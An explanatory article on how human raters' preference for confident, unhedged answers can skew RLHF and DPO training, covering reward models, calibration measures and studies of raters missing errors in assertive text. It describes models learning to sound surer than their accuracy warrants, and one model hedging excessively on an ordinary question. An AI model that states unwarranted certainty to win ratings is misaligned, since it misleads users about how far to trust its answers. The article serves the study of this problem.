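# How human raters' preference for confident answers affects the training of AI models

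## How ratings train a model, and how answers signal confidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of the models' answers. It is useful because nobody has managed to write down a rule that separates good answers from bad ones, but most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. Raters, the people developers pay or ask to make these choices, react to an answer's tone as well as its content. If they tend to mark down answers that express doubt, or to miss mistakes in answers that sound sure, their judgements can teach a model to sound surer than it should.

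### From one choice to a trained assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model to predict them, and finally adjusts the instruction-following model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

Suppose a model gives two answers to the prompt "What is the capital of Tanzania?": "It's Dodoma" and "I think it's Dodoma". Both are correct, though Dar es Salaam is a tempting wrong answer because it is the bigger city. If a rater picks "It's Dodoma", the developer stores the prompt, both answers and a label for the winner. A collection of such records is called preference data.

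The label doesn't show why the rater chose an answer. The rater may find doubt irritating or may just like short answers, and the label would be the same. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both can be wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers generally reduce this to a win or loss before training.

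The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer taken together. Developers tie the scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry rule, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the gap between two scores, it gives 50% for equal scores, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the probabilities, because the gaps stay the same. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

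If a hundred raters compare the two Dodoma answers and 54 choose the one without "I think", the average is smallest when σ(gap) = 0.54, which puts the gap at ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16, in favour of the plainer answer. Nobody could tell so small a lean from chance in a hundred labels, and raters often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But the reward model learned from rankings on some 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers to each, which makes between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Over that many pairs, the quirks of individual raters mostly cancel out, leaving any lean that the raters share.

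In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters don't need to see these answers. What the reward model learned about "I think" from geography questions may affect answers about medicine or tax. Developers add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, and how much a gap of 0.16 shifts the assistant's wording depends on the strength of that penalty.

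Direct preference optimization (DPO), described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the assistant without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry rule, with that change in probability as the score, so a lean in the preference data can affect the assistant in the same way.

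Some preference labels now come from LLM judges, language models that do the human rater's job. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs about a dollar or more, while one from an LLM judge costs less than a cent. Most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now come from LLM judges. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise but a lot of bias. If most raters dislike hedging, that shared preference would be an exception, because it would bias the human labels. In mathematics and some other fields, a program can check the answer, so developers can reward correctness without relying on human or LLM judgments.

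Developers' instructions to raters also matter. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. They also told raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. The resulting model sometimes hedged excessively. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that raters had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned this preference, but they did not test this. The case is still a useful counterexample from 2022, because the training process does not inherently favour confidence and could teach a model to express doubt just as well.

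Later models mostly erred toward certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine chat models in 2023 and found that six expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that, without special prompting, most models' hedges still match their accuracy poorly.

### One answer in four wordings

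A model that has settled on Dodoma can put it in several ways:

- Plain statement: "It's Dodoma."
- With a strengthener: "I'm certain it's Dodoma."
- With a hedge: "I think it's Dodoma, but I'm not sure."
- With a numerical confidence: "Dodoma. Confidence: 70%."

A strengthener is wording that expresses certainty, and a hedge, which Zhou and colleagues call a weakener, is wording that expresses doubt. A plain statement has neither. Zhou and colleagues picked out 76 strengthening phrases and 105 hedging phrases from the answers they collected.

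Assertiveness is how firmly an answer is worded, regardless of how likely it is to be right, and it can vary while the task stays the same. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models a hidden instruction to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. A separate group of raters then scored each answer's assertiveness from 1 to 5, and they gave higher scores to the answers that were meant to be assertive.

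Stated confidence is a number the model gives for its own answer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, obtained it by asking models for a score from 0 to 10 after each answer. They distinguished it from the probability the model computes for the words it produces. The two can differ. For example, a model could give "Dodoma" a probability of 60% internally and then write "Confidence: 95%".

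How confident an answer sounds is separate from its fluency, which concerns grammar and spelling, and from its correctness. All four Dodoma answers are fluent, while "Definitely Dodoma capital is" is assertive but ungrammatical. Replacing Dodoma with Dar es Salaam would make all four answers wrong without changing their tone.

Readers seem to treat a plain statement as confident, much like one with a strengthener, rather than as neutral. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions about obscure capitals with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time both when it opened with a strengthener and when it was stated plainly, but chose to look it up about 90% of the time when it opened with a hedge. So a model can come to sound certain just by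 dropping its hedges.

The study was small, its participants all lived in the United States, and it is easy to say "I'd look it up" about capital-city trivia. Participants also differed in how they treated strengtheners that included a softening word, with some relying on them and others not. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* also notes that people differ substantially in how much doubt they hear in the same hedge.

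### Calibration and how researchers measure it

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so calibration describes a set of answers rather than a single one. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a model that makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven of them are right, but not if only four are.

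The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines as a weighted average. Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

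Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right, so accuracy in that bin is 80%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It states 30% confidence on the other five and gets two right, so accuracy is 40% and the gap is again 0.10. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

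If training then raises every stated confidence to 90% without changing the answers, all ten fall into one bin with an accuracy of 60%, and the ECE triples to 0.30. A preference for confident wording could cause this kind of damage, and a test of accuracy alone would not show it because the model is right as often as before.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 30% would also score 0.30, so a rise in ECE does not by itself establish overconfidence. ECE also depends on the bins, as Pavlovic stresses. If the original ten answers are put into a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, because the overconfident half offsets the underconfident half, and the ECE falls to zero. A low ECE also does not mean that a model is accurate or informative. Pavlovic imagines a classifier that labels ten pictures, seven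 of them of cats, and says "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence does not show which three labels are wrong.

ECE also needs numbers, but most answers express confidence in words, so someone has to decide what number "probably" stands for. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has three small language models read sentences containing hedging phrases and score the confidence they convey from 0 to 100, ignoring the facts. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* treats the average of people's scores as the true value, but acknowledges that this is not ideal when people differ so much. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) uses ECE only for numerical confidence. For confidence in words, it uses Yule's Y, a measure of association between two yes-or-no variables. Calibration figures for wording therefore depend on who or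 what scored the phrases, and often can't be compared across papers.

### Three claims about raters

Discussions of overconfident assistants tend to conflate three claims: that raters like assertive answers, that raters dislike hedged answers, and that raters overlook errors in assertive answers. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

Comparing ratings of "I'm certain it's Dodoma" and "It's Dodoma" would show whether raters like assertiveness, and comparing "It's Dodoma" with "I think it's Dodoma" would show whether they dislike hedges. Testing whether confident wording makes raters overlook errors requires a false answer, but raters don't have to say which answer they prefer. An experimenter would show some raters "I'm certain it's Dar es Salaam" and others "I think it's Dar es Salaam", ask both groups whether the answer contains a factual error, and see which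 group misses it more often.

Only one of the claims might hold for a given rater. Someone might dislike hedges without liking an answer more because it says "I'm certain". Zhou and colleagues interpreted the preference data they examined this way, as showing a bias against doubt but no preference for certainty. Someone who knows Tanzania well would notice the Dar es Salaam error however confidently it was stated, but might still like a firm answer. A rater with no feelings about tone might check less carefully when nothing in the wording prompts a check, and Hosking and colleagues measured this kind of oversight.

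Much of the evidence fits more than one of the claims. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's assertiveness and its overall quality score, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation. Because the assertiveness scale runs from hesitant to authoritative, this correlation could reflect a reward for firmness, a penalty for doubt, or both. Their other results suggest that the penalty is larger, since the instruction to sound uncertain produced the worst-rated answers, while the instruction to sound authoritative raised scores only slightly. But the instruction to sound uncertain also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so some of the low scores may reflect refusals rather than hedging. Hosking and colleagues add that the causation could run the other way, with raters perceiving good answers as more assertive.

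The three tendencies affect a reward model differently. If raters like firmness or dislike doubt, assertive wording earns extra reward whether the answer is right or wrong. If they only overlook errors in assertive answers, the extra reward goes to wrong answers, since a right answer has no error to miss. An answer key would help raters catch errors but do little to change their preference for assertive wording.

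Raters are sometimes right to prefer an answer without a hedge. When a rater knows that Tanzania's capital is Dodoma, "It's Dodoma" is the better answer because a hedge would signal unwarranted doubt. But if the rater can't tell whether the capital is Dodoma or Dar es Salaam and marks down "I think" with either answer, the ratings no longer depend on whether the doubt was justified. A model trained on those ratings gets no reward for hedging where it is likely to be wrong.

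## Why people trust confident speakers, and when they should

Readers who can't check an answer can still judge it by its wording. People usually sound surer about things they know, so a confident tone is often a sign that the speaker is right. Psychologists call relying on this sign the confidence heuristic. It helps when more confident speakers are more often right, but otherwise it can mislead.

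### The confidence heuristic

Thomas and McFadyen named the confidence heuristic in 1995, in a purely theoretical paper. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably speak more confidently than Ben, and he does well to go along with her even if she never mentions her sister.

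The theory assumes that speakers sound more confident when they have stronger information, and that listeners give more weight to confident speakers. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that when two people want the same outcome but one is better informed, these habits lead them to the best joint choice. The result doesn't cover people whose interests differ. A used-car dealer may know far more about a car than the customer, but the customer has little reason to trust a confident promise that it will last another five years.

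Pulford and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of students, who earned the most money when they both chose the right answer. In the first experiment, 56 students tried to identify a suspect from nine photographs. On most trials, one partner had a good police-style likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one, and they could talk but not show each other the pictures. Students with the poor likenesses picked the suspect 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner, compared with only 7% for people working alone with the same likenesses in a pilot study. In an easier task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, the better-informed partner's answer prevailed on about 86% of trials. A further experiment found no significant difference between partners who talked face to face and partners who typed messages, so written words seem to be enough.

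In that last experiment, the better-informed partner was the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials, so speaking first was a fairly good sign of knowledge. But students who often suggested an answer first also tended to get their way when their evidence was weak.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, explain that both advisors leaned the same way on every stock, but where one said 65%, the other would say 80%. The advisors were therefore right about the direction equally often, on 18 of 24 stocks. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident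 advisor. Confidence also made an advisor seem more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, seem to have been right more often.

The students may have had a better reason to prefer the overconfident advisor than this suggests. If a stock rises, a forecast of 80% looks better than one of 65%, and the advisors had the direction right on three stocks out of four. A student who scored them one stock at a time would have found the overconfident advisor closer to the outcome more often. Sah and colleagues add that the students apparently had no money at stake in their choice, so they had little reason to keep careful track.

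Confident wording might also benefit from being easy to read. Some psychologists think people mistake the ease of taking in a statement, called processing fluency, for a sign that it is true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in easily read colours such as blue and red, and others were in fainter ones such as yellow and light blue. Students judged the fainter statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the clearer ones more often.

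In principle, a hedge could make an answer seem less true just by adding words to read, but the colour effect was small and may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. Repetition has a larger effect: people rate statements they have seen before as truer. *Reversing the Truth Effect* explains this as something people learn, because statements that are easy to process have usually turned out to be true. When one of its experiments changed that relationship during a learning phase, the effect reversed. If this is right, people rely on ease of processing, much as they rely on confidence, because it has worked before.

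### When confidence is evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a confident tone is worth. Suppose a speaker answers 100 questions about capital cities and gets 60 right. The speaker says "I'm certain" with 45 of the 60 right answers but only 5 of the 40 wrong ones, and says "I'm not sure, but maybe" with all the others. The chance that an "I'm certain" answer is right is then:

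P(right, given "I'm certain") = (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%

A listener who knows nothing about capitals should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that an answer is right from 60% to 90% on hearing "I'm certain". They should lower it to 30% on hearing "I'm not sure, but maybe", because only 15 of those 50 answers are right. If listeners take the two phrases to mean roughly 90% and 30%, the speaker is calibrated, and trusting the confident answers is good reasoning.

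"I'm certain" is strong evidence here that an answer is right, because the speaker is six times as likely to say it when right as when wrong (0.75 against 0.125). Now suppose the speaker notices that people like certainty and starts to say "I'm certain" with 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. The phrase no longer helps listeners tell which answers are right, even though the speaker knows as much about capitals as before.

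| Speaker | Wording | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | "I'm certain" | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Calibrated | "I'm not sure, but maybe" | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Nearly always certain | "I'm certain" | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| Nearly always certain | "I'm not sure, but maybe" | 6 | 4 | 60% |

A listener who hasn't noticed the change still gives every "I'm certain" answer a 90% chance of being right, when only 60% of them are. Accepting all the confident answers used to mean accepting 5 wrong ones, and now it means accepting 36. The listener also underrates the few hedged answers, giving them a 30% chance when 60% of them are right. The listener reasons the same way as before and can't tell from any single answer that the speaker has changed.

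Courts have run into this problem with witnesses. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer might tell a witness who had hesitantly identified a suspect that the choice was clearly right. At trial, the witness would honestly express high confidence, and the jury would convict because of it. The extra confidence came from the officer's approval, so it wasn't evidence of what the witness had seen.

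Confident wording in AI answers has been only a weak sign that they are right. In tests that Zhou and colleagues ran on chat models in 2023, 53% of the answers with strengtheners (phrases such as "I'm certain") were right, compared with 32% of the hedged answers. A reader who took "I'm certain" to mean a 90% chance of being right would have greatly overestimated those models' accuracy.

### What listeners do when a confident speaker errs

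People can correct for overconfidence once they see a confident speaker make a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this with mock witnesses in two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read versions of a courtroom transcript. They believed a confident witness more than an uncertain one, unless the transcript showed that the witness had got a time wrong by an hour and a half, in which case they believed the confident witness less. In the other, 103 people compared a confident and an uncertain witness who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident one until they learned that both had made a mistake about something else that day, then favoured the uncertain one.

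Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) conclude in *The benefits of knowing what you know* that people presume confidence is a valid clue until they get evidence about how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when that evidence is missing or costs something. Participants earned lottery tickets for accurately guessing people's weights from photographs, with help from a fictional advisor. The advisor was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong about all five photographs.

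When participants learned after each photograph whether the advisor had been right, they gave their lowest credibility ratings to advisors who were confident and wrong. Without that feedback, they rated confident advisors as more credible (3.54 against 3.20), and whether the advisor was right made no difference. Confidence had a larger effect on participants' own guesses, which moved 93% of the way towards a confident advisor's answer and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's.

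A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. Of the participants with an unconfident advisor, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident advisor. Confidence made people less likely to check the advice, as well as more likely to believe it. Among participants who never bought feedback, those with a confident advisor followed the advice about twice as closely as those with an unconfident one. However, participants chose whether to buy feedback, so other differences between them could have contributed.

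A rater who sees each answer once and never learns whether it was right is in much the same position as the participants without feedback. The rater can't use a model's past errors to judge how much to trust its confidence, especially if the interface doesn't show which model wrote which answer. A single answer also can't show whether a model's confidence varies, which is another useful clue. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025) reports that advisors who make several predictions can seem more expert if their confidence varies from one to the next, even when it is lower on average. The paper also reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, so some raters may discount extreme certainty even without feedback.

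Raters can often look things up, but this takes time, and the behavior of the participants who had to pay for feedback suggests that raters will do it less often for confident answers. Raters who already know the subject can mark down an error without looking anything up. Raters also usually compare two answers, which can alert them to an error. If one answer gives Tanzania's capital as Dodoma and the other gives it as Dar es Salaam, at least one must be wrong, so the rater has a reason to check. Raters don't get this warning when both answers give Dar es Salaam and differ only in tone.

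### How readers treat AI answers

Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game to test how feedback affects people's reliance on an AI system. In the version without feedback, people trusted plain statements as readily as strengtheners. The researchers then had three new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds each with a fictional AI agent called Marvin. In each round, players saw Marvin's full answer to a question about an obscure capital, chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer, and then got feedback on their choice. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing.

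For one group, Marvin used strengtheners only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones. These players made the right choice 97% of the time, which suggests that people can use such wording very well when it is dependable.

For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers in confident wording during the first 20 rounds, then matched wording to accuracy for the remaining 30. Players relied on the confident wrong answers 73% of the time. In the later rounds, they made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for players who had instead seen five right answers with hedges.

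Relying on Marvin early on was reasonable. About two thirds of its answers with strengtheners were right in the first 20 rounds, so a player who relied on all of them would have gained points. The lasting harm came later, presumably because players still distrusted strengtheners after they had become reliable. Players also relied on hedged answers slightly more often than a comparison group did (9% against 3%), although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying. Still, the result suggests that feedback doesn't fully correct misplaced trust or distrust, even when people get it after every answer.

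An answer can also inspire confidence without words like "certainly". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. Processing fluency can't easily explain this, since a longer text takes more effort to read. People may instead take a long explanation as a sign that the answer has good reasons behind it. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the models' own confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the models', and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

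Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges directly with 210 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read recorded conversations in which a person described puzzle pieces to an AI model, which had to find each piece and place it. They judged the model's latest message and said whether they would accept the move. The model had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time, but participants who saw its original messages rated its apparent confidence at 85.5 out of 100. They accepted 79% of the right moves and 78% of the wrong ones, so the messages did not help them tell right moves from wrong ones.

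Other participants saw the same messages with a precise description of the chosen piece, which they could compare with the instruction. They accepted 57% of the wrong moves. For another group, the researchers added hedges to the described messages for about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance.

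No real assistant could hedge this precisely, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong. The researchers therefore tried hedges that a model could produce, adding one whenever the model's stated beliefs were spread across many pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong. But about 64% of all the model's choices in these puzzles were wrong, so the hedges gave very little information about which moves were wrong.

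Participants still took the hedges seriously. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because participants took the lack of a warning as reassurance. These figures are tentative because the fall for wrong moves was not statistically significant, and the fall for right moves rests on only 13 moves and was not tested separately. Participants also had nothing to lose by accepting a bad move in a recorded game. But the pattern is what Bayes' rule would predict for listeners who treat nearly uninformative hedges as informative.

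### A standard for judging bias

If confidence is sometimes good evidence, a preference for confident answers is not automatically a bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, offer a standard for reward models that also works for raters. It ranks four kinds of answer from best to worst:

1. Right and direct: "It's Dodoma."
2. Right but hedged: "I think it's Dodoma."
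3. Wrong but hedged: "I think it's Dar es Salaam."
4. Wrong and direct: "It's Dar es Salaam."

The standard ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging makes a right answer less useful, but it makes a wrong answer less harmful because it invites a check. Fein and colleagues allow ties between neighbouring places in the ranking. A rater who knows that Tanzania's capital is Dodoma breaks the standard by ranking "I think it's Dar es Salaam" below "It's Dar es Salaam."

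The ranking doesn't say how large the differences should be, and this matters for a hedge that carries no information. Suppose hedging a right answer costs a model an amount a in reward, and hedging a wrong answer gains it an amount b. If the model has a probability p of being right, hedging pays on average when:

(1 − p) × b > p × a, or equivalently p < b / (a + b)

If a and b both equal 1, the speaker who is right 60% of the time and hedges at random loses an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 per hedge, so training would discourage random hedging. If a stays at 1 and b is 3, each hedge gains an average of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would score highest by hedging all of them. Both rewards fit the ranking, so a reward can meet the standard and still produce hedges that don't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

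The standard is harder to apply when a rater can't check the answer, because the rater doesn't know which half of the ranking applies. Suppose a rater thinks a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right and must choose between a direct and a hedged version of it. If the rater considers needless doubt and misplaced trust equally bad, the direct version is the better choice. Over 100 such pairs, the rater would therefore choose the direct version every time. About 60 of those choices would agree with the ranking, and about 40 would reward a wrong answer for sounding sure.

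This rater's labels look like those of someone who dislikes hedges, though the rater has no such prejudice. So we can't tell from Zhou and colleagues' finding alone, that raters chose hedged answers less often in existing preference data, whether the raters judged badly or just couldn't tell which answers were right. Fein and colleagues limit their ranking to a reward model "with capability on a task", and it makes sense to hold people to it only when they know the answer or can find it. A rater who can't do either would still show a bias by choosing the unhedged version of an answer they think is probably wrong.

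## Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

A rater may give a wrong answer a good score because they didn't notice the error, or because they noticed it and decided the answer deserved the score anyway. If a rater gives full marks to "It's Dar es Salaam", the preference data looks the same in both cases. An answer key helps a rater who misses errors, but a rater who tolerates them needs different instructions. Hosking and colleagues looked for both problems in 2023, and their work is the main evidence that assertive wording affects which errors raters report.

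### How much an error costs an answer

Hosking and colleagues started with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by AI models and some by people. One group of online workers checked each text for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no for each. Nine of these were harmful content, bad grammar, repetition, irrelevance, bad formatting, self-contradiction, refusal of a reasonable request, factual mistakes, and misrepresentation of something in the request, which the researchers called inconsistency. The other, scope, covered chatbots that gave opinions as if they were people or offered to do things they couldn't, such as making a phone call. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

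The researchers then estimated how many points each kind of error took off the score:

predicted score = starting score − w₁ × (refusal) − w₂ × (factual error) − …

Each bracket is 1 if the text has the error and 0 if it doesn't. The weights come from Lasso regression, which penalises their total size, so an error type that explains little gets a weight of zero. Six of the ten types kept a weight. Refusal lowered a text's score the most, and factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The four types with zero weight were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that raters would forgive a harmful answer.

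Rarity can't explain why refusal outweighed factual errors. Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors more than those of common ones, and workers reported refusals in only about 2% of these texts, against 6% for factual errors. More recent data also suggests that people dislike refusals. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) analyses which features predict people's choices in preference data, and finds that visitors to LMArena, a public site for comparing models, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

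The low weight on factual errors probably reflects a mixture of tolerance and oversight. The people who scored quality were not told to look for errors, so they may have missed some that workers in the other group found by checking. The regression would then give errors a low weight even if raters cared about the ones they noticed. Refusals, by contrast, are obvious to everyone. Workers who checked the same text also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable error reports make any weight look smaller than it is. Errors affected scores more when the same people had checked for them first, which also suggests that oversight played a part.

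Raters do give truth some weight. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a similar regression on 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, and the regression used these comparisons to predict which answer the human rater had chosen. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose the more truthful answer, but no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. Raters could therefore easily pick a less truthful answer because of its other features. The estimate also depends on how well GPT-4 could recognise the truth, and in 2023 it was far from perfect at this.

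Raters may disagree about what they are supposed to judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who takes the second meaning could see a factual error and reasonably consider it irrelevant.

Raters can miss errors even when accuracy is the only criterion. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. A single unsupported sentence is supposed to make the whole summary unfaithful. If people followed this rule, their labels would match the score of each summary's worst sentence. If they went by their overall impression, their labels would be closer to the average score of its sentences. Even with one unsupported sentence, a three-sentence summary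 would average two thirds.

Five language models judged the summaries sentence by sentence. The human labels were closer to the average by the judgements of all five models in two of the collections, and by the judgements of three models in the other two. The researchers then looked at summaries that people had passed although all five models had objected to the same sentence. A manual check confirmed 50% to 89% of these objections, depending on the collection. Again, the labels don't show whether people overlooked the false sentence or thought it too minor to matter.

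To test the effect of overall impressions, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some responses that a model had written for a completely different request, such as a product description in place of instructions for making sloe gin. Workers rated the mismatched text below the response it was paired with more than 97% of the time. They also reported more factual errors in the mismatched texts, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They reported more self-contradictions too, but no more repetition or refusals. It seems that people who dislike a text are more likely to believe that it contains mistakes, and a hesitant tone might have the same effect.

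### How tone changed the errors raters reported

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 new texts from five models. They instructed the models to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. A baseline group of texts had no style instruction. Raters again reported errors without seeing the instructions.

An instruction about tone might change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves and treated their own findings as an estimate of the true error rate. The figures for factual errors, leaving out refusals, were:

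| Tone | Texts in which raters reported an error | Texts in which the researchers found one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts and the most in the cautious texts, the reverse of what the researchers found.

It is tempting to read the last column as the share of errors that raters caught, but raters also report errors that aren't there. Let e be the share of texts with an error, d the chance that raters report an error in one of those texts, and f the chance that they report one in a text that has none. Then:

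reported rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

The ratio equals the detection rate d only if the false-alarm rate f is zero. For the cautious texts, d is 57% if f is zero. If f is 4%, d falls to (0.071 − 0.875 × 0.04) / 0.125, or about 29%. If f is 6.8%, d is only 9%, which is also the most that raters could have caught in the assertive texts. The published rates therefore fit two explanations. Raters may have overlooked more errors when the text sounded sure, or they may have overlooked most errors whatever the tone and reported false errors more often in the cautious texts.

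False alarms are common enough for this to matter. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), people marked the exact words in a text that contained an error or a propaganda technique. The researchers reviewed 108 of these marks and judged only 45.3% to be correct, although the people had passed a qualification task. If the same share of reports had been correct in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, raters would have caught about 4% of the errors in assertive texts, 10% at baseline and 26% in cautious texts. The order would stay the same, but this assumes that false alarms make up the same share of reports for every tone.

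Both explanations are a problem for training, because wrong answers get too much reward when raters overlook errors, and correct answers get too little when raters imagine them. In either case, a model can improve its ratings by sounding more confident.

Tone had a similar effect on errors that raters could find without looking anything up, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why they missed errors. To spot an inconsistency, a rater only has to compare the text with the request on the screen. Raters reported inconsistencies in 2.6% of the assertive texts, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. The raters' figure was 13% of the researchers' for assertive texts, compared with 33% at baseline and 58% for cautious texts. Repetition can also be found just by reading the text, but raters reported it in only 1.2% of assertive texts, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Tone made no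 significant difference to how often raters reported contradictions, irrelevant material or formatting errors.

### How well the result holds up

The researchers' own check is the weakest part of the experiment. They knew what they expected to find and could recognise assertive texts. If they searched harder for errors in those texts, the gap between their figures and the raters' would look bigger than it was. They acknowledge that their judgements are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings".

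The check was also small. The researchers' rates correspond to 12 errors in 59 baseline texts, 14 in 57 assertive texts and 6 in 48 cautious texts. Allowing for chance in those counts alone, the ratio could plausibly be 6% to 14% for assertive texts, 13% to 36% for baseline texts, and 29% or more for cautious texts. The assertive and cautious ranges are well apart, but the baseline range overlaps with both.

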